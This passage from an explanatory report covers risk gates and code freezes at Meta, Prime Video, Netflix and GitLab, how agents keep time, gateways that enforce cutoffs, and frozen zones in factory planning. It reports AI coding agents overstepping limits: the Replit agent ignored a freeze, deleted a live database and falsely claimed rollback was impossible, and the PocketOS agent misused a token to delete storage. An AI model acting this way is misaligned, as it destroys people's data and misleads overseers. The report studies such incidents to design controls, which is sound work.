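where h is now the cost of holding the change back or having somebody examine it. With one p for every change, this is the ordinary cutoff. If each change has its own p, the dangerous ones should stop early and the trivial ones perhaps never, so the gate should tighten as the event approaches.

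Meta's first gates used logistic regression, a statistical method that adds up weighted facts about a change and converts the total into a probability. One version scored files and another scored whole changes. When set to stop 27.3% of changes, the same share as the experts' folders, the file version would have caught 56% of incidents and the whole-change version 60.8%. The most useful facts were simple, such as whether any of the files had been involved in an earlier incident and whether they belonged to a core service.

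In the data, changes with more reviewers and changes to better-tested files were riskier, probably because engineers already review and test dangerous code more heavily. But a risk score that rose with each extra reviewer would have encouraged people to avoid review. Mockus and colleagues found they could replace such factors with others without making the predictions noticeably worse, so they chose factors that led to sensible advice for engineers.

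### What Meta's score catches

Meta calls the result the Diff Risk Score ("diff" is its word for a code change). Abreu and colleagues describe three levels of gate, which block the riskiest 5% of changes on weekends, 10% when an incident would have a medium impact, and 50% in periods of very high use, such as Black Friday.

The researchers tested the score on past data. They trained the models on changes made up to May 2023, then used them to score 181,052 later changes, 305 of which had caused serious incidents. They counted how many of the 305 fell in the blocked group. Blocking 5%, 10% or 50% of changes at random would catch about the same share of the 305.

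| Share of changes blocked | Incidents caught by the 2024 baseline (logistic regression) | Incidents caught by the tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (weekends) | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% (medium impact) | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% (high impact) | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The language model reads the code in a change, while the regression uses only facts about the change. Meta started with a 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, trained it further on the company's own code changes, and then tuned it on examples labelled 1 if they had caused an incident and 0 if they had not. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the answer 1. Without the tuning on labelled examples, the model did worse than the regression at every level. With that tuning, it beat the regression and also a tuned model more than twice its size that lacked the earlier training on code changes. The gains were similar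 in a second part of the company, which had 160 incidents.

Most of the changes such a gate stops are harmless, because incidents are rare. At the 5% level, the regression would have blocked about 9,050 changes to catch 57 incidents, or roughly one incident per 160 changes. Raising the level from 10% to 50% would have blocked another 72,000 changes and caught 173 more incidents, about one per 420. A full freeze would have blocked the remaining 90,500 changes to catch the last 47 incidents, about one per 1,900.

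These ratios give a rough test of how many changes to freeze. Freezing the safest half is worthwhile only if an incident during the event does at least 1,900 times as much harm as delaying one change. Strictly, only the extra harm of having the incident during the event rather than later should count, since a faulty change held back until January may simply cause its incident then. An incident on Black Friday might well meet that test for a payments system, but seems unlikely to for an internal calendar. A better risk score makes a full freeze harder to justify, because the ratio for the safest half rises to about 2,600 with the tuned language model.

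Tests on past data can overstate how many incidents a gate would prevent. They count an incident as caught if the gate would have flagged the change, even though the author or a reviewer could still have let it through. The records may also be unreliable, because Meta was already using an earlier gate for part of the test period. If that gate stopped a faulty change and the author fixed it, the records would show a harmless change, and a new model that flagged the original danger would appear to be wrong.

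### Live freezes at Meta

An engineer whose change is blocked can wait for the freeze to end, rework the change until its score falls, or escalate. Abreu and colleagues describe standard reasons for escalating to managers, who may allow the change. The default is to wait, which for a weekend freeze means until Monday morning.

Mockus and colleagues report how this worked over three days of record traffic in July 2023, when Meta used the file version of the regression. Of every 1,000 changes, the gate stopped 260. Engineers released 88 of these themselves by selecting a pre-approved reason. They escalated 10 for approval and got it for about three. The remaining 170 or so waited up to three days. Meta had no serious incidents in that period.

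Very little of the work reached a senior person, which is encouraging because reviewers tire quickly. However, a third of the blocked changes went in because the engineer who wanted them vouched for them. That engineer often knows the change best, but has an obvious interest in getting it through.

The largest trial ran from mid-November 2023 into January 2024 and included several frozen periods. The whole-change version of the score blocked 16% of changes, and engineers released about a third of those by giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter's freeze, 42% more changes went in and serious incidents fell by 52%, so serious incidents per change fell by about two-thirds.

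Mockus and colleagues credit the risk model. It probably contributed, but a two-thirds fall is more than one would expect from it alone. On past data, the regression caught 27.9% of incidents when it blocked 10% of changes, and the freeze in the previous winter would also have prevented some incidents. Meta's testing, products and traffic may all have changed between the two winters. The safer conclusion is that Meta let in many more changes without any visible increase in harm.

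In August 2025 Meta announced that the score had helped it eliminate major code freezes. It said that during one partner event in 2024, its engineers had landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have stopped, with minimal impact on production. For comparison, *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of changes are submitted at Meta every day. Meta also said that changes to configuration, the settings that control how code runs, were another large source of incidents, and that its models for those changes were at an earlier stage.

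Meta still uses some code freezes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that approves safe changes without a human reviewer. For changes written by people, one of its checks is that no code freeze applies. The paper also suggests that the score has improved, giving the example of a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The tuned model of 2024 caught 42.3% when flagging the same share of changes.

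The same paper shows why pressure to avoid freezes is growing. Changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. A freeze of the same length now produces a larger backlog, with fewer reviewers available for each change.

Meta responded by raising the share of changes eligible for automatic approval from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. Changes that went through the system caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. The system selects the changes least likely to cause trouble, so this comparison makes it look better than it is. Adams and colleagues say the figure is not a causal estimate.

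Engineers also want to know why the gate has stopped them. Liu and colleagues write that engineers can't act on a score alone, and that people come to ignore warnings that come without reasons. They therefore highlight the two most suspicious blocks of a change, using the language model's attention weights, which indicate how heavily it draws on each part of its input. In changes that had caused real outages, the highlighted blocks covered the lines at fault 54% of the time, and engineers had to read about 26% of the changed lines. This should help a reviewer who has little time, though it misses nearly half of the faults.

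### Prime Video's test on past data

Prime Video streams American football and Premier League matches to millions of viewers, and it freezes all deployments around such broadcasts. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a gate could replace these freezes. Unlike Meta's regression, the gate uses no information about who wrote a change or about past incidents in the same files. The researchers left this information out to avoid privacy problems and so that the gate would work on new projects with no history.

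After an incident, Amazon engineers must write a report that links the incident to the change that caused it. The researchers drew their data from these reports and kept only the links they were confident about, which left 149 risky changes. They added 2,831 safe changes to match the rate at Prime Video, where about 5% of changes lead to such a report.

The team described each change with 28 features. Some measure the structure of the code, such as how deeply its conditions are nested or how many functions it contains. Others count the lines and files changed, classify the purpose of the change, or count violations of coding style. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model from Anthropic, extracted the measurements of structure and size, so the team did not have to maintain separate tools for each programming language. On 60 samples, its measurements correlated reasonably well with those of conventional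 scripts (0.73).

The best model was XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. It gives every change a score between 0 and 1. The usual threshold for flagging a change is 0.5, but that misses too many risky changes when only one change in 20 is risky. Kurup and colleagues tried nine thresholds and chose 0.2, which best balanced missed risks against false alarms.

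They report precision, the share of flagged changes that were really risky, and recall, the share of risky changes that the model flagged. For XGBoost these were 0.926 and 0.788. Multiplying them out for the 2,980 changes gives the approximate workload:

| Method | Changes flagged | Risky changes caught, out of 149 | Safe changes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full freeze | 2,980 | 149 | 2,831 |
| XGBoost | 127 | 117 | 10 |
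| Random forest (another tree method) | 152 | 124 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted with examples | 739 | 116 | 623 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 30 | 226 |

The prompted language model caught about as many risky changes as XGBoost, but it flagged 740 changes in total, compared with XGBoost's 127. A team with an hour before kick-off could check 127 changes much more easily. The gap may be smaller now, since Sonnet 4.5 improved on Sonnet 3.7 and Anthropic has since replaced it with stronger models. XGBoost was also trained on Prime Video's own incidents, while the language model was given only six examples. At Meta, too, language models beat the regression only after being tuned on the company's records.

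These results come from a test on past data, not a live freeze. Kurup and colleagues intend the system to flag changes for people to review. Before anyone relies on it, they plan to run it in the background during broadcasts and compare its predictions with what happens. They mixed changes from different dates when they divided the data for training and testing, so the model could learn from changes made after the ones it was tested on, which no live gate can do. Meta's test was stricter because it kept the changes in chronological order.

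That difference is one reason not to compare the two companies' results directly. Prime Video's model flagged about 4% of changes and caught 79% of the risky ones, while Meta's tuned model blocked 5% and caught 26%. But risky changes made up 5% of Prime Video's data and 0.17% of Meta's, and rare events are much harder to predict. The number of changed lines was among the better predictors of an incident at Meta, but at Prime Video the counts of changed lines and files did poorly on their own, and leaving them out made almost no difference. A company that wants a risk gate will therefore have to test one on its own records.

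Kurup and colleagues suggest that the gate could greatly reduce the scope of freezes without compromising safety. Their figures make this doubtful for the biggest broadcasts. XGBoost missed about 32 risky changes, so roughly 1.1% of the changes it cleared would have caused an incident. If engineers released 100 cleared changes during a match, they should expect about one incident that a full freeze would have prevented. Prime Video would do better to use the gate in the days before a match, when engineers have time to fix what it misses, and to keep a short full freeze for the match itself.

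### Netflix's case against freezes, and the companies that keep them

Netflix has gone furthest in rejecting the full freeze. QCon San Francisco's *The Freeze Paradox* (2026) outlines a talk that two Netflix staff, Prachi Jain and Sandhya Narayan, prepared for a conference in November 2026. They argue that in a system as large as Netflix's, not releasing code is itself a risk, because bugs stay in place and security patches wait. The freeze also gives a false sense of safety, they argue, which ends when it lifts and the backlog of changes reaches users all at once.

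Part of their argument concerns freezes that companies impose after something has broken, which are closer to an emergency stop than a cutoff. The rest also applies to planned events, and Netflix's replacement for freezes covers both. Netflix classifies each service by its importance and how much else would fail with it. The pipeline combines this with test coverage and a measure of confidence in the release, and the team that owns the service decides whether to go ahead, even during a major launch. New code goes to a small share of users first, then to one region at a time. Teams can bypass the controls, but the system records when they do.

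Unlike scoring, releasing in stages limits the harm from a faulty change, because the fault reaches only a few users at first and engineers who spot it then can withdraw the change before it spreads. This reduces both C and the repair time in the break-even calculation, so the same change can safely go out closer to the event. The published outline gives no incident counts, so it is hard to say how much Netflix has gained.

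GitLab, which makes software for developers, still freezes production changes. Rehab's *docs*, an edit to the company's handbook, attributes this to the immediate effect on customers and the shortage of staff to handle incidents during holidays and company gatherings. GitLab's *Hard Production Change Lock* (2025) covered Thanksgiving, from 26 November to 1 December, and a second *Hard Production Change Lock* (2025) ran from 22 December to 5 January. Both also stopped changes to feature flags, the switches that turn on code already installed. Without that rule, engineers could install a new feature before a freeze and switch it on during the freeze.

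According to GitLab's *Production Change Lock*, an automatic check halts any deployment during the frozen period. The owner of a service can override the check by changing one setting, but an exemption still needs approval from a senior director or a delegate. The check therefore stops accidental deployments, but preventing unapproved overrides depends on people following the rule, and AI coding agents have not always followed such rules.

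The managers interviewed in IT Brew's *How to pull off a successful holiday change freeze* agree with much of what Netflix's staff say about the side effects of freezes, but think planning can limit them. Bryan Krieger of RapidScale advises warning product managers well in advance so they can set priorities and avoid a rush. Maxime Petazzoni of Traversal would make an exception for serious security flaws, which companies have often promised customers they will fix within a set time. Petazzoni would also spread the postponed releases across January.

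This is a reasonable reply for a company of ordinary size. Meta trained its score on 855,282 changes, 1,981 of which had caused incidents, and most companies have far less data. A freeze needs no data, and everyone understands it. A risk gate also doesn't make engineers available during a holiday. When the main worry is that nobody will be there to repair a fault, blocking all changes for a few days may be cheaper than building a system to decide which ones to block. The argument weakens as the freeze gets longer and the company releases more code.

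### Evidence on whether freezes reduce incidents

There is very little measured evidence on whether holding back changes works. Mockus and colleagues call the research on freezes scant, despite their wide use, and say controlled experiments on software quality are rare because a serious outage can be too expensive to risk. Meta compared a winter under a risk gate with a winter under an older freeze, but the comparison included no winter with neither.

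A full freeze prevents incidents that new code would have caused during the frozen period, but not outages caused by failed hardware, network faults or a surge of customers. It also only postpones some of the incidents it appears to prevent. In Meta's test data, about one change in 600 caused a serious incident. At that rate, a department that makes 100 changes a day would have an incident roughly every six days. After a ten-day freeze, it would have 1,000 changes waiting and should expect one or two incidents from them, about as many as the freeze avoided.

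Those incidents may well do less harm after the holiday, when traffic is lower and staff are back, and Mockus and colleagues say that weekend freezes are mainly meant to delay incidents until weekdays. But a company that counts only the incidents during a freeze will overestimate how much the freeze helps. It would also need to count incidents from the rush of changes beforehand and the backlog afterwards, and weight each incident by the damage it did.

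The closest experimental evidence is a randomised trial at Meta, which Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues reported in July 2026 in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. It covered more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%, on ordinary days as well as before events. For a random share of them, the system assigned an extra reviewer and showed a warning if the change's author tried to proceed without approval. Authors could bypass the warning by giving a reason, or clear it with a plan for switching the change off quickly. Such a plan shortens the repair time but doesn't make an error less likely.

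The extra step led to more comments and more revisions. It raised the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. So this kind of soft block does change what engineers do. These results cover only reviews and risk scores, so they don't show whether the extra step prevented outages.

Even with a trial of that size, it would be difficult to detect a difference in incidents. If about one in 110 of these changes caused an incident, as in the 2024 test of the tuned model, 15,000 changes would produce around 135 incidents, or fewer than 70 per group if split evenly. Chance variation could easily hide a true reduction of a fifth.

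## AI coding agents and freezes that existed only as instructions

At Meta and GitLab, the deployment pipeline enforces freezes. People using AI coding agents have sometimes had only a written instruction telling the agent to stop making changes. In July 2025, one agent deleted a company's live database despite such an instruction.

### The Replit incident

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, who founded the SaaStr community for software entrepreneurs, spent more than 100 hours over nine days using it to build an application. Tom's Hardware reported that in the first eight days he complained of unrequested changes, overwritten code and invented data.

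By the ninth day he had declared a "code and action freeze". According to SaaStr's own account, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze wasn't tied to a launch or other event, so it wasn't a time-based cutoff, but it shows what can happen when someone declares a freeze and nothing enforces it.

That day Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live database, which held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,190 company profiles. SaaStr hadn't realised that the development and live versions shared one database. A command the agent ran during development therefore destroyed live data.

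Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked when database queries came back empty, and broken an instruction to wait for human approval. This reply is weak evidence of the cause. Lemkin had already described the deletion as a breach of the freeze in his question, and a language model can produce a fluent story about panic whether or not anything like it happened.

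The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. That was false, and he recovered the data himself. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. SaaStr says the false claim nearly prevented the recovery. Such a false claim would lengthen the repair time in the break-even calculation, since people who believe their data is gone may not try to restore it.

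Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reported. Within days Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically. It also made restoring easier and gave the agent access to Replit's own documentation. By October 2025 it had added a plan mode, which, according to Sawers (2025), lets the agent discuss and organise work without changing code or data.

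Separating the databases is the most useful of these changes because it limits the agent regardless of the prompt. Plan mode comes closer to a freeze, but SaaStr doubted that it would enforce one. According to Replit's current documentation, the live database is read-only in the database tool, but the published application can still write to it. Faulty code from the agent could therefore damage live data once somebody publishes the code.

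Repeating a warning may make an agent more likely to obey, but a long task gives it many chances to break the freeze. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking the freeze at each opportunity, and that the opportunities are independent. Over 200 opportunities, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If the chance at each opportunity is 1%, the total rises to about 87%.

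### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Press reports also linked AI tools to several outages at Amazon in late 2025 and early 2026. None of the reports mentions a freeze, but they show what happens when an agent has wide permissions. Amazon disputes much of the reporting.

In mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a customer-facing system, four people told the Financial Times. The agent chose to delete and recreate the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report, which also describes a second incident involving Amazon's Q Developer tool. According to the report, both tools had the same permissions as the engineer using them, and neither change needed a second person's approval.

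Amazon says a misconfigured set of permissions caused the December interruption, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one region, and that the claim of a second event at AWS, its cloud business, is entirely false. Amazon nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

Amazon told reporters that the involvement of AI tools in the December deletion was a coincidence and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. If so, the limits outside the model were too loose to stop the deletion, whether the engineer or the AI tool chose it. The two accounts are compatible on this point, which is the one that matters for a cutoff.

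The second dispute followed four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site within a week in March 2026, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that this reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss them. A senior vice president wrote to staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

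The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which also draws on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false, and told Fortune (2026) that these engineers do not need senior sign-off. It also says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code.

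Business Insider also reported a 90-day "code safety reset" on 335 critical systems. According to NDTV, engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them. The reset began after failures rather than before an event, so it resembles the reactive freezes that Netflix's staff criticise. The reported sign-off rule would be a standing approval requirement with no time-based cutoff.

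In the one shopping-site incident that Amazon connects with AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Blocking the agent's actions would not have helped, because a person made the change. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes a similar case from early 2026. An agent posted wrong advice on an internal forum without its user's approval, a colleague acted on it, and for almost two hours engineers had access to data they weren't supposed to see. To cover such cases, a cutoff has to operate in the system it protects, where it can stop risky actions by people as well as agents.

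### Instructions that failed in 2026

No widely reported case from 2026 involves an agent acting during a declared freeze, and the closest cases involve other kinds of instruction. Futurism reports that Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, gave an agent control of her computer and it nearly wiped her email inbox, ignoring her instructions to stop, so a typed "stop" is evidently not a dependable way to halt an agent in an emergency.

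In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It found an access token meant for a narrower purpose and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's cloud provider. The provider did not ask for confirmation, and the volume also held the backups.

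Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the deletion took nine seconds and that the newest surviving backup was three months old. Nobody could have intervened in that time. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* concludes that safety rules in prompts do not work as enforceable controls. These incidents became news because they went badly, so they show that instructions can fail but not how often.

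### What language models know about time

A cutoff that exists only as an instruction has another weakness, because the agent has to determine when it starts to apply. A language model has no internal clock, but it can infer the time from clues in its text or look it up with a tool.

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that models can associate the number of tokens, the small pieces of text they read and write, with the passage of time, though some do this better than others. The association is also unreliable in practice, because some providers now offer the same model at different speeds, as *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out.

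In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents running GPT-5.1 negotiate a job offer with four, five or six minutes to agree. Each message used up the time it would take a person to say it. The agents closed 12 of 300 deals when they were told only the total time at the start, and 97 when every message also showed the seconds remaining.

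The same model closed at least 98% of deals when the limit was a number of turns instead of minutes, so its difficulty was with minutes, not with negotiating or counting turns. Showing it the remaining time helped a lot, but two-thirds of the negotiations still ended without a deal.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* examined whether agents recognise that information has gone out of date. Its test set pairs conversations with time gaps of different lengths. At least five people judged whether each final question called for a fresh check, and only the 3,016 cases where they clearly agreed were kept. Without timestamps, the models matched people's choices about as often as guessing would (50% on the measure used). With timestamps, no model reached 65%. Prompting helped most models only a little, while further training looked more promising.

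The wording of a prompt can also affect how well a model handles deadlines. *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models could tell if an action was still possible before a deadline. Some models answered every question correctly when the prompt was conversational, but their accuracy fell by 25 to 62 percentage points when the researchers reworded it without changing its meaning. A freeze instruction that works in a test could therefore fail after someone rewords the prompt.

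Newer models do better. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three recent agents on 222 tasks, including programming, office work and research. Each task included a short instruction to work for a full stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Every agent could look up the time. Each agent did every task three times with a different period each time, the longest typically 16 times the shortest.

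| Result | Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Ended too early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Ended too late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical factor by which the running time missed the request | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

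When Astra finished late, it usually overran only slightly. Fable took roughly as long as the task needed regardless of the request, except on open-ended work, where there was always more to do. The difference came mainly from the models, since it persisted when the researchers swapped the surrounding software.

The test asked agents to keep working until a certain time rather than stop before one, so finishing late isn't the same as breaking a cutoff. But in one worrying run, Fable was asked to work for 75 seconds and reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, then answered after fifteen. An agent like that could choose an action before a cutoff and carry it out long afterwards without checking the time in between.

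The researchers also asked agents how long their finished runs had taken, and found that the agents depended on time information provided to them. When Sol could see the run's timestamps, its answers were typically within about 7% of the actual time. Without timestamps and other time clues, its answers were typically off by a factor of 5.4, and those of the other two agents by a factor of about 2.6. Each agent did each task only once per requested period, so the results for single tasks are noisy, but the overall pattern is clear.

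Better timekeeping would not settle the matter in any case. Replit's agent needed no clock to follow its freeze, which already applied.

### Enforcing a cutoff outside the model

Suppose an online shop launches a product at 9 a.m. on Monday, and a coding agent may not change the live shop after 5 p.m. on Friday. To enforce this cutoff, the shop can send each of the agent's tool calls through a gateway, a program between the agent and the systems it can change, which forwards only the calls that the rules allow. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of its design guidance for agents, recommends this arrangement. Without the gateway, the rule exists only in the prompt, as it did at Replit.

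The gateway should refuse a request whenever it can't reach a decision. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes this as the default, so that an action proceeds only if every relevant control approves it. With the opposite default, a fault in the gateway on Friday night would lift the freeze, possibly without anyone noticing. The checks need not slow the agent down, since each decision in the paper's prototype took less than ten microseconds, but the prototype hasn't yet been tested with a live agent.

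The gateway also needs a clock that the agent can't change. A coding agent may control the clock on the machine it works on, and could reset it by accident while testing a feature that depends on the date. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko kept their timer outside the agents' working environment for a similar reason. Time zones are a more ordinary hazard. If the shop is in London and the launch is in July, a 5 p.m. cutoff falls at 4 p.m. universal time, and a gateway that sets it for 5 p.m. universal time gives the agent an extra hour.

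AWS suggests sorting an agent's actions into three tiers: those it may take alone, those it may take while notifying someone, and those that need approval. A cutoff moves some actions into the third tier at a set time, such as 5 p.m. on Friday. The list of blocked actions should describe effects rather than particular commands. A rule against deleting databases would not have covered the PocketOS case, where the agent deleted the storage underneath the database. Blocking everything except a short list of permitted actions is safer, though it will stop some harmless work.

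Even a good list can miss a combination of actions. The five-plane paper points out that ordinary permission systems judge each request separately. An agent might have permission to edit the test version of the shop and to start a routine job that copies the test version to the live one. Each step looks harmless, but together they change the live shop during the freeze. To prevent this, the gateway has to consider earlier steps, or the list has to include the copying job.

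The agent's credentials should stop working at the cutoff, because an agent with a valid password or token can bypass the gateway. The PocketOS agent did its damage with a token nobody had meant it to use that way. Each credential that can change the live shop should expire after its normal lifetime or at the cutoff, whichever comes first. Otherwise an hour-long token issued at 4:55 p.m. would remain valid until 5:55. The five-plane paper adds that an agent delegating work to another should pass on no more authority than it has itself. That would prevent a helper agent from holding a token that outlasts the cutoff.

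Expiring credentials create a problem for jobs already running. For example, the agent might start converting the customer database to a new format at 4:40 p.m., a job that takes 45 minutes. If its credential expires at 5 p.m., the database may be left half converted, which could be worse than either the old format or the new one. If the job continues unchecked, it makes changes during the freeze, when perhaps nobody is watching.

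The simplest solution is to refuse to start a job that might not finish in time. If a conversion can take up to 90 minutes and undoing it can take an hour, the last safe start before a 5 p.m. deadline is 2:30 p.m. The 90-minute estimate should come from records of past jobs, not from the agent. In AgentTime, agents' forecasts of their own running times were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. Most were too high, which would only leave some of Friday afternoon unused, but up to about a third of Astra's and Fable's were too low.

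Some jobs will run past the cutoff, so each long job needs a plan in advance, either to finish under a credential that covers only that job or to return to a saved checkpoint. Queued jobs need a fresh check when they start, because otherwise the agent could schedule a change on Friday morning that runs on Sunday, after the cutoff.

After the cutoff, the agent should keep read-only access. If the freeze removes all access, the people on duty lose the agent's help in finding faults and drafting repairs, and will be tempted to restore its full permissions. Emergency access should use a separate, short-lived credential controlled by a named person. Without one, an engineer in a hurry may let the agent use their own account, which gives it all of the engineer's permissions.

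Finally, the gateway should log every override. AWS recommends recording who decided, why and when, and the five-plane paper calls for records that reveal any later tampering. Without a log, nobody can tell afterwards whether the freeze held or whether many exceptions had made it meaningless. The agent's own account is no substitute because it can be wrong, as it was when Lemkin asked about his backups.

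### When the blocked agent could fix the outage

A strict block prevents the agent from fixing the shop if it breaks on Saturday night, even though the agent may know the code better than the engineer on call and can start work immediately. According to the outline of the Netflix talk from QCon San Francisco, a freeze can also outlast the period in which a team could have reversed an earlier change. The Electric Elves researchers met a version of this problem when their agents waited for answers while the delay became more harmful.

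Agents have done some of their worst damage while trying to fix things. The PocketOS agent was dealing with a credentials problem. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervention before the outages at AWS, although Amazon rejects the newspaper's account. An outage also puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation, where its usual error rate may not reliably predict how often it will make mistakes.

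A rough calculation helps separate safe repairs from dangerous ones. Suppose an outage costs $1,000 a minute and the engineer on call takes 20 minutes to respond, so waiting costs $20,000. If the agent has unrestricted access and a 2% chance of destroying data worth $1 million, letting it act alone also costs $20,000 on average, which is no better than waiting. If the agent can only restore the previous version of the shop, and there is a 2% chance of a mistaken restore that does $20,000 of damage, letting it act alone costs $400 on average.

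During a freeze, the agent should probably be allowed to undo recent changes but not to make new ones. This works only if undoing them is safe. Going back to Friday's code is usually easy, but restoring the database from Friday would erase Saturday's orders. The agent should send any other repair to the engineer, with its diagnosis and a proposed fix. AWS advises setting a time limit on such requests, after which they pass to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default.

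The default needs some thought here, because leaving a broken shop alone is not safe. A team could decide in advance to switch off the faulty feature, or show customers a holding page, if neither reviewer answers within ten minutes. The reviewers also need restore instructions that don't depend on the agent. Replit's current guide, for example, tells users to select the database as an additional option when they roll back, and a reviewer working at two in the morning could easily overlook that step.

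## Factory schedules that planning software may not change

There is little measured evidence on software release freezes, but researchers have simulated frozen factory schedules since the 1980s. The planning software mostly does arithmetic, recalculating what a factory should make and when.

### How a plan changes

Much of this software uses a method called material requirements planning, or MRP. *Enhancing Rolling Horizon Production Planning Through Stochastic Optimization* (Schlenkrich, Seiringer and colleagues, 2024) describes its four steps. The software subtracts the stock on hand from the expected demand for a product, groups the remainder into batches, and counts back from each due date to find when production must start. It then repeats the calculation for every component on the parts list. Factories rerun the whole calculation, often weekly, as customers revise their orders.

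One revised order can therefore change the timing of dozens of parts. Planners call this instability nervousness. In *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems*, Blackburn, Kropp and Millen (1986) point out that it is especially disruptive when production has many stages, because a change at one stage can force changes at others.

Late changes to a production schedule cost more than early ones. According to Lin, Krajewski and colleagues (1994), in *The effects of environmental factors on the design of master production scheduling*, enlarging a batch at short notice can mean extra machine set-ups, rush fees, or taking parts meant for another product. Shrinking one leaves parts piling up and workers idle. For one product in their model, changing the plan by a single unit costs 10 when production is three periods away, about 1 when it is ten periods away, and nothing beyond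 twelve. They set the cost of changes closer than three periods high enough to rule them out.

Frequent replanning can also change a plan even when little has happened. The chip maker NXP recalculates its two-year production plan every week, although patterning a silicon wafer typically takes 10 to 15 weeks. Weijers, Sluijter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Plan Stability in Semiconductor Manufacturing Through Stochastic Optimization*, explain that the software often rates many different plans as equally good, so a small change in the figures can make it switch from one to another.

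### The frozen zone

The usual remedy is a frozen zone covering the nearest days or weeks of the plan. Inside it, the software may only send a message, and a human planner has to make any change. The event is the date an order is due, so each order has its own cutoff. The frozen zone moves forward as time passes.

SAP, whose business software many manufacturers use, calls its version the planning time fence. According to SAP's *Examining Additional Topics in Production Planning*, the fence runs for a set number of working days from today, and each product can have its own. The software may change an order it has planned at any time until the order's finish date falls inside the fence. After that, only the planner can change it, by hand. If new demand appears inside the fence, the software creates an order to meet it but dates that order at the end of the fence, which leaves the existing plan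 unchanged.

In older SAP documentation, *Firming Type* describes some stricter settings, under which the software creates no new orders inside the fence and leaves the shortage for a person to solve. SAP's *Planning Time Fence* advises companies to consider the longest lead time of their materials when they set the fence's length. If the fence is much shorter, the software can still schedule production before the parts could arrive.

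Microsoft's Dynamics 365 has a similar rule. Its *master plans* describes a freeze fence, a period when the software neither changes planned orders nor suggests new ones. *Firm planned orders* describes a separate setting that automatically turns planned orders into firm ones as their dates approach. A factory can therefore let the software carry out the plan unattended without letting it change the plan.

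### A surge in week two

Suppose a factory builds and sells 100 pumps a week and has 30 in stock. Its plan covers ten weeks, and the first three are frozen. On Monday of week 1, a customer orders 80 extra pumps for week 2.

| Week | Demand | Output with no frozen zone | Stock at end of week | Output with three weeks frozen | Stock at end of week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 30 |
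| 2 | 180 | 150 | 0 | 100 | −50 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | −50 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| 5 to 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

With no frozen zone, the software would take 30 pumps from stock and raise the week 2 batch to 150. It would also call for 50 more motors by next Monday. If motors take two weeks to arrive, the factory should have ordered them last week, so somebody would have to ask the supplier to deliver faster or take motors from another product. Standard MRP also ignores capacity, as Schlenkrich and colleagues note, so it might schedule 150 pumps on a line that can build only 120.

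With the frozen zone, the first three batches stay at 100. The software creates an order for the missing 50 pumps at the end of the zone, which adds them to week 4. The customer gets 30 of the extra pumps on time and the other 50 two weeks late.

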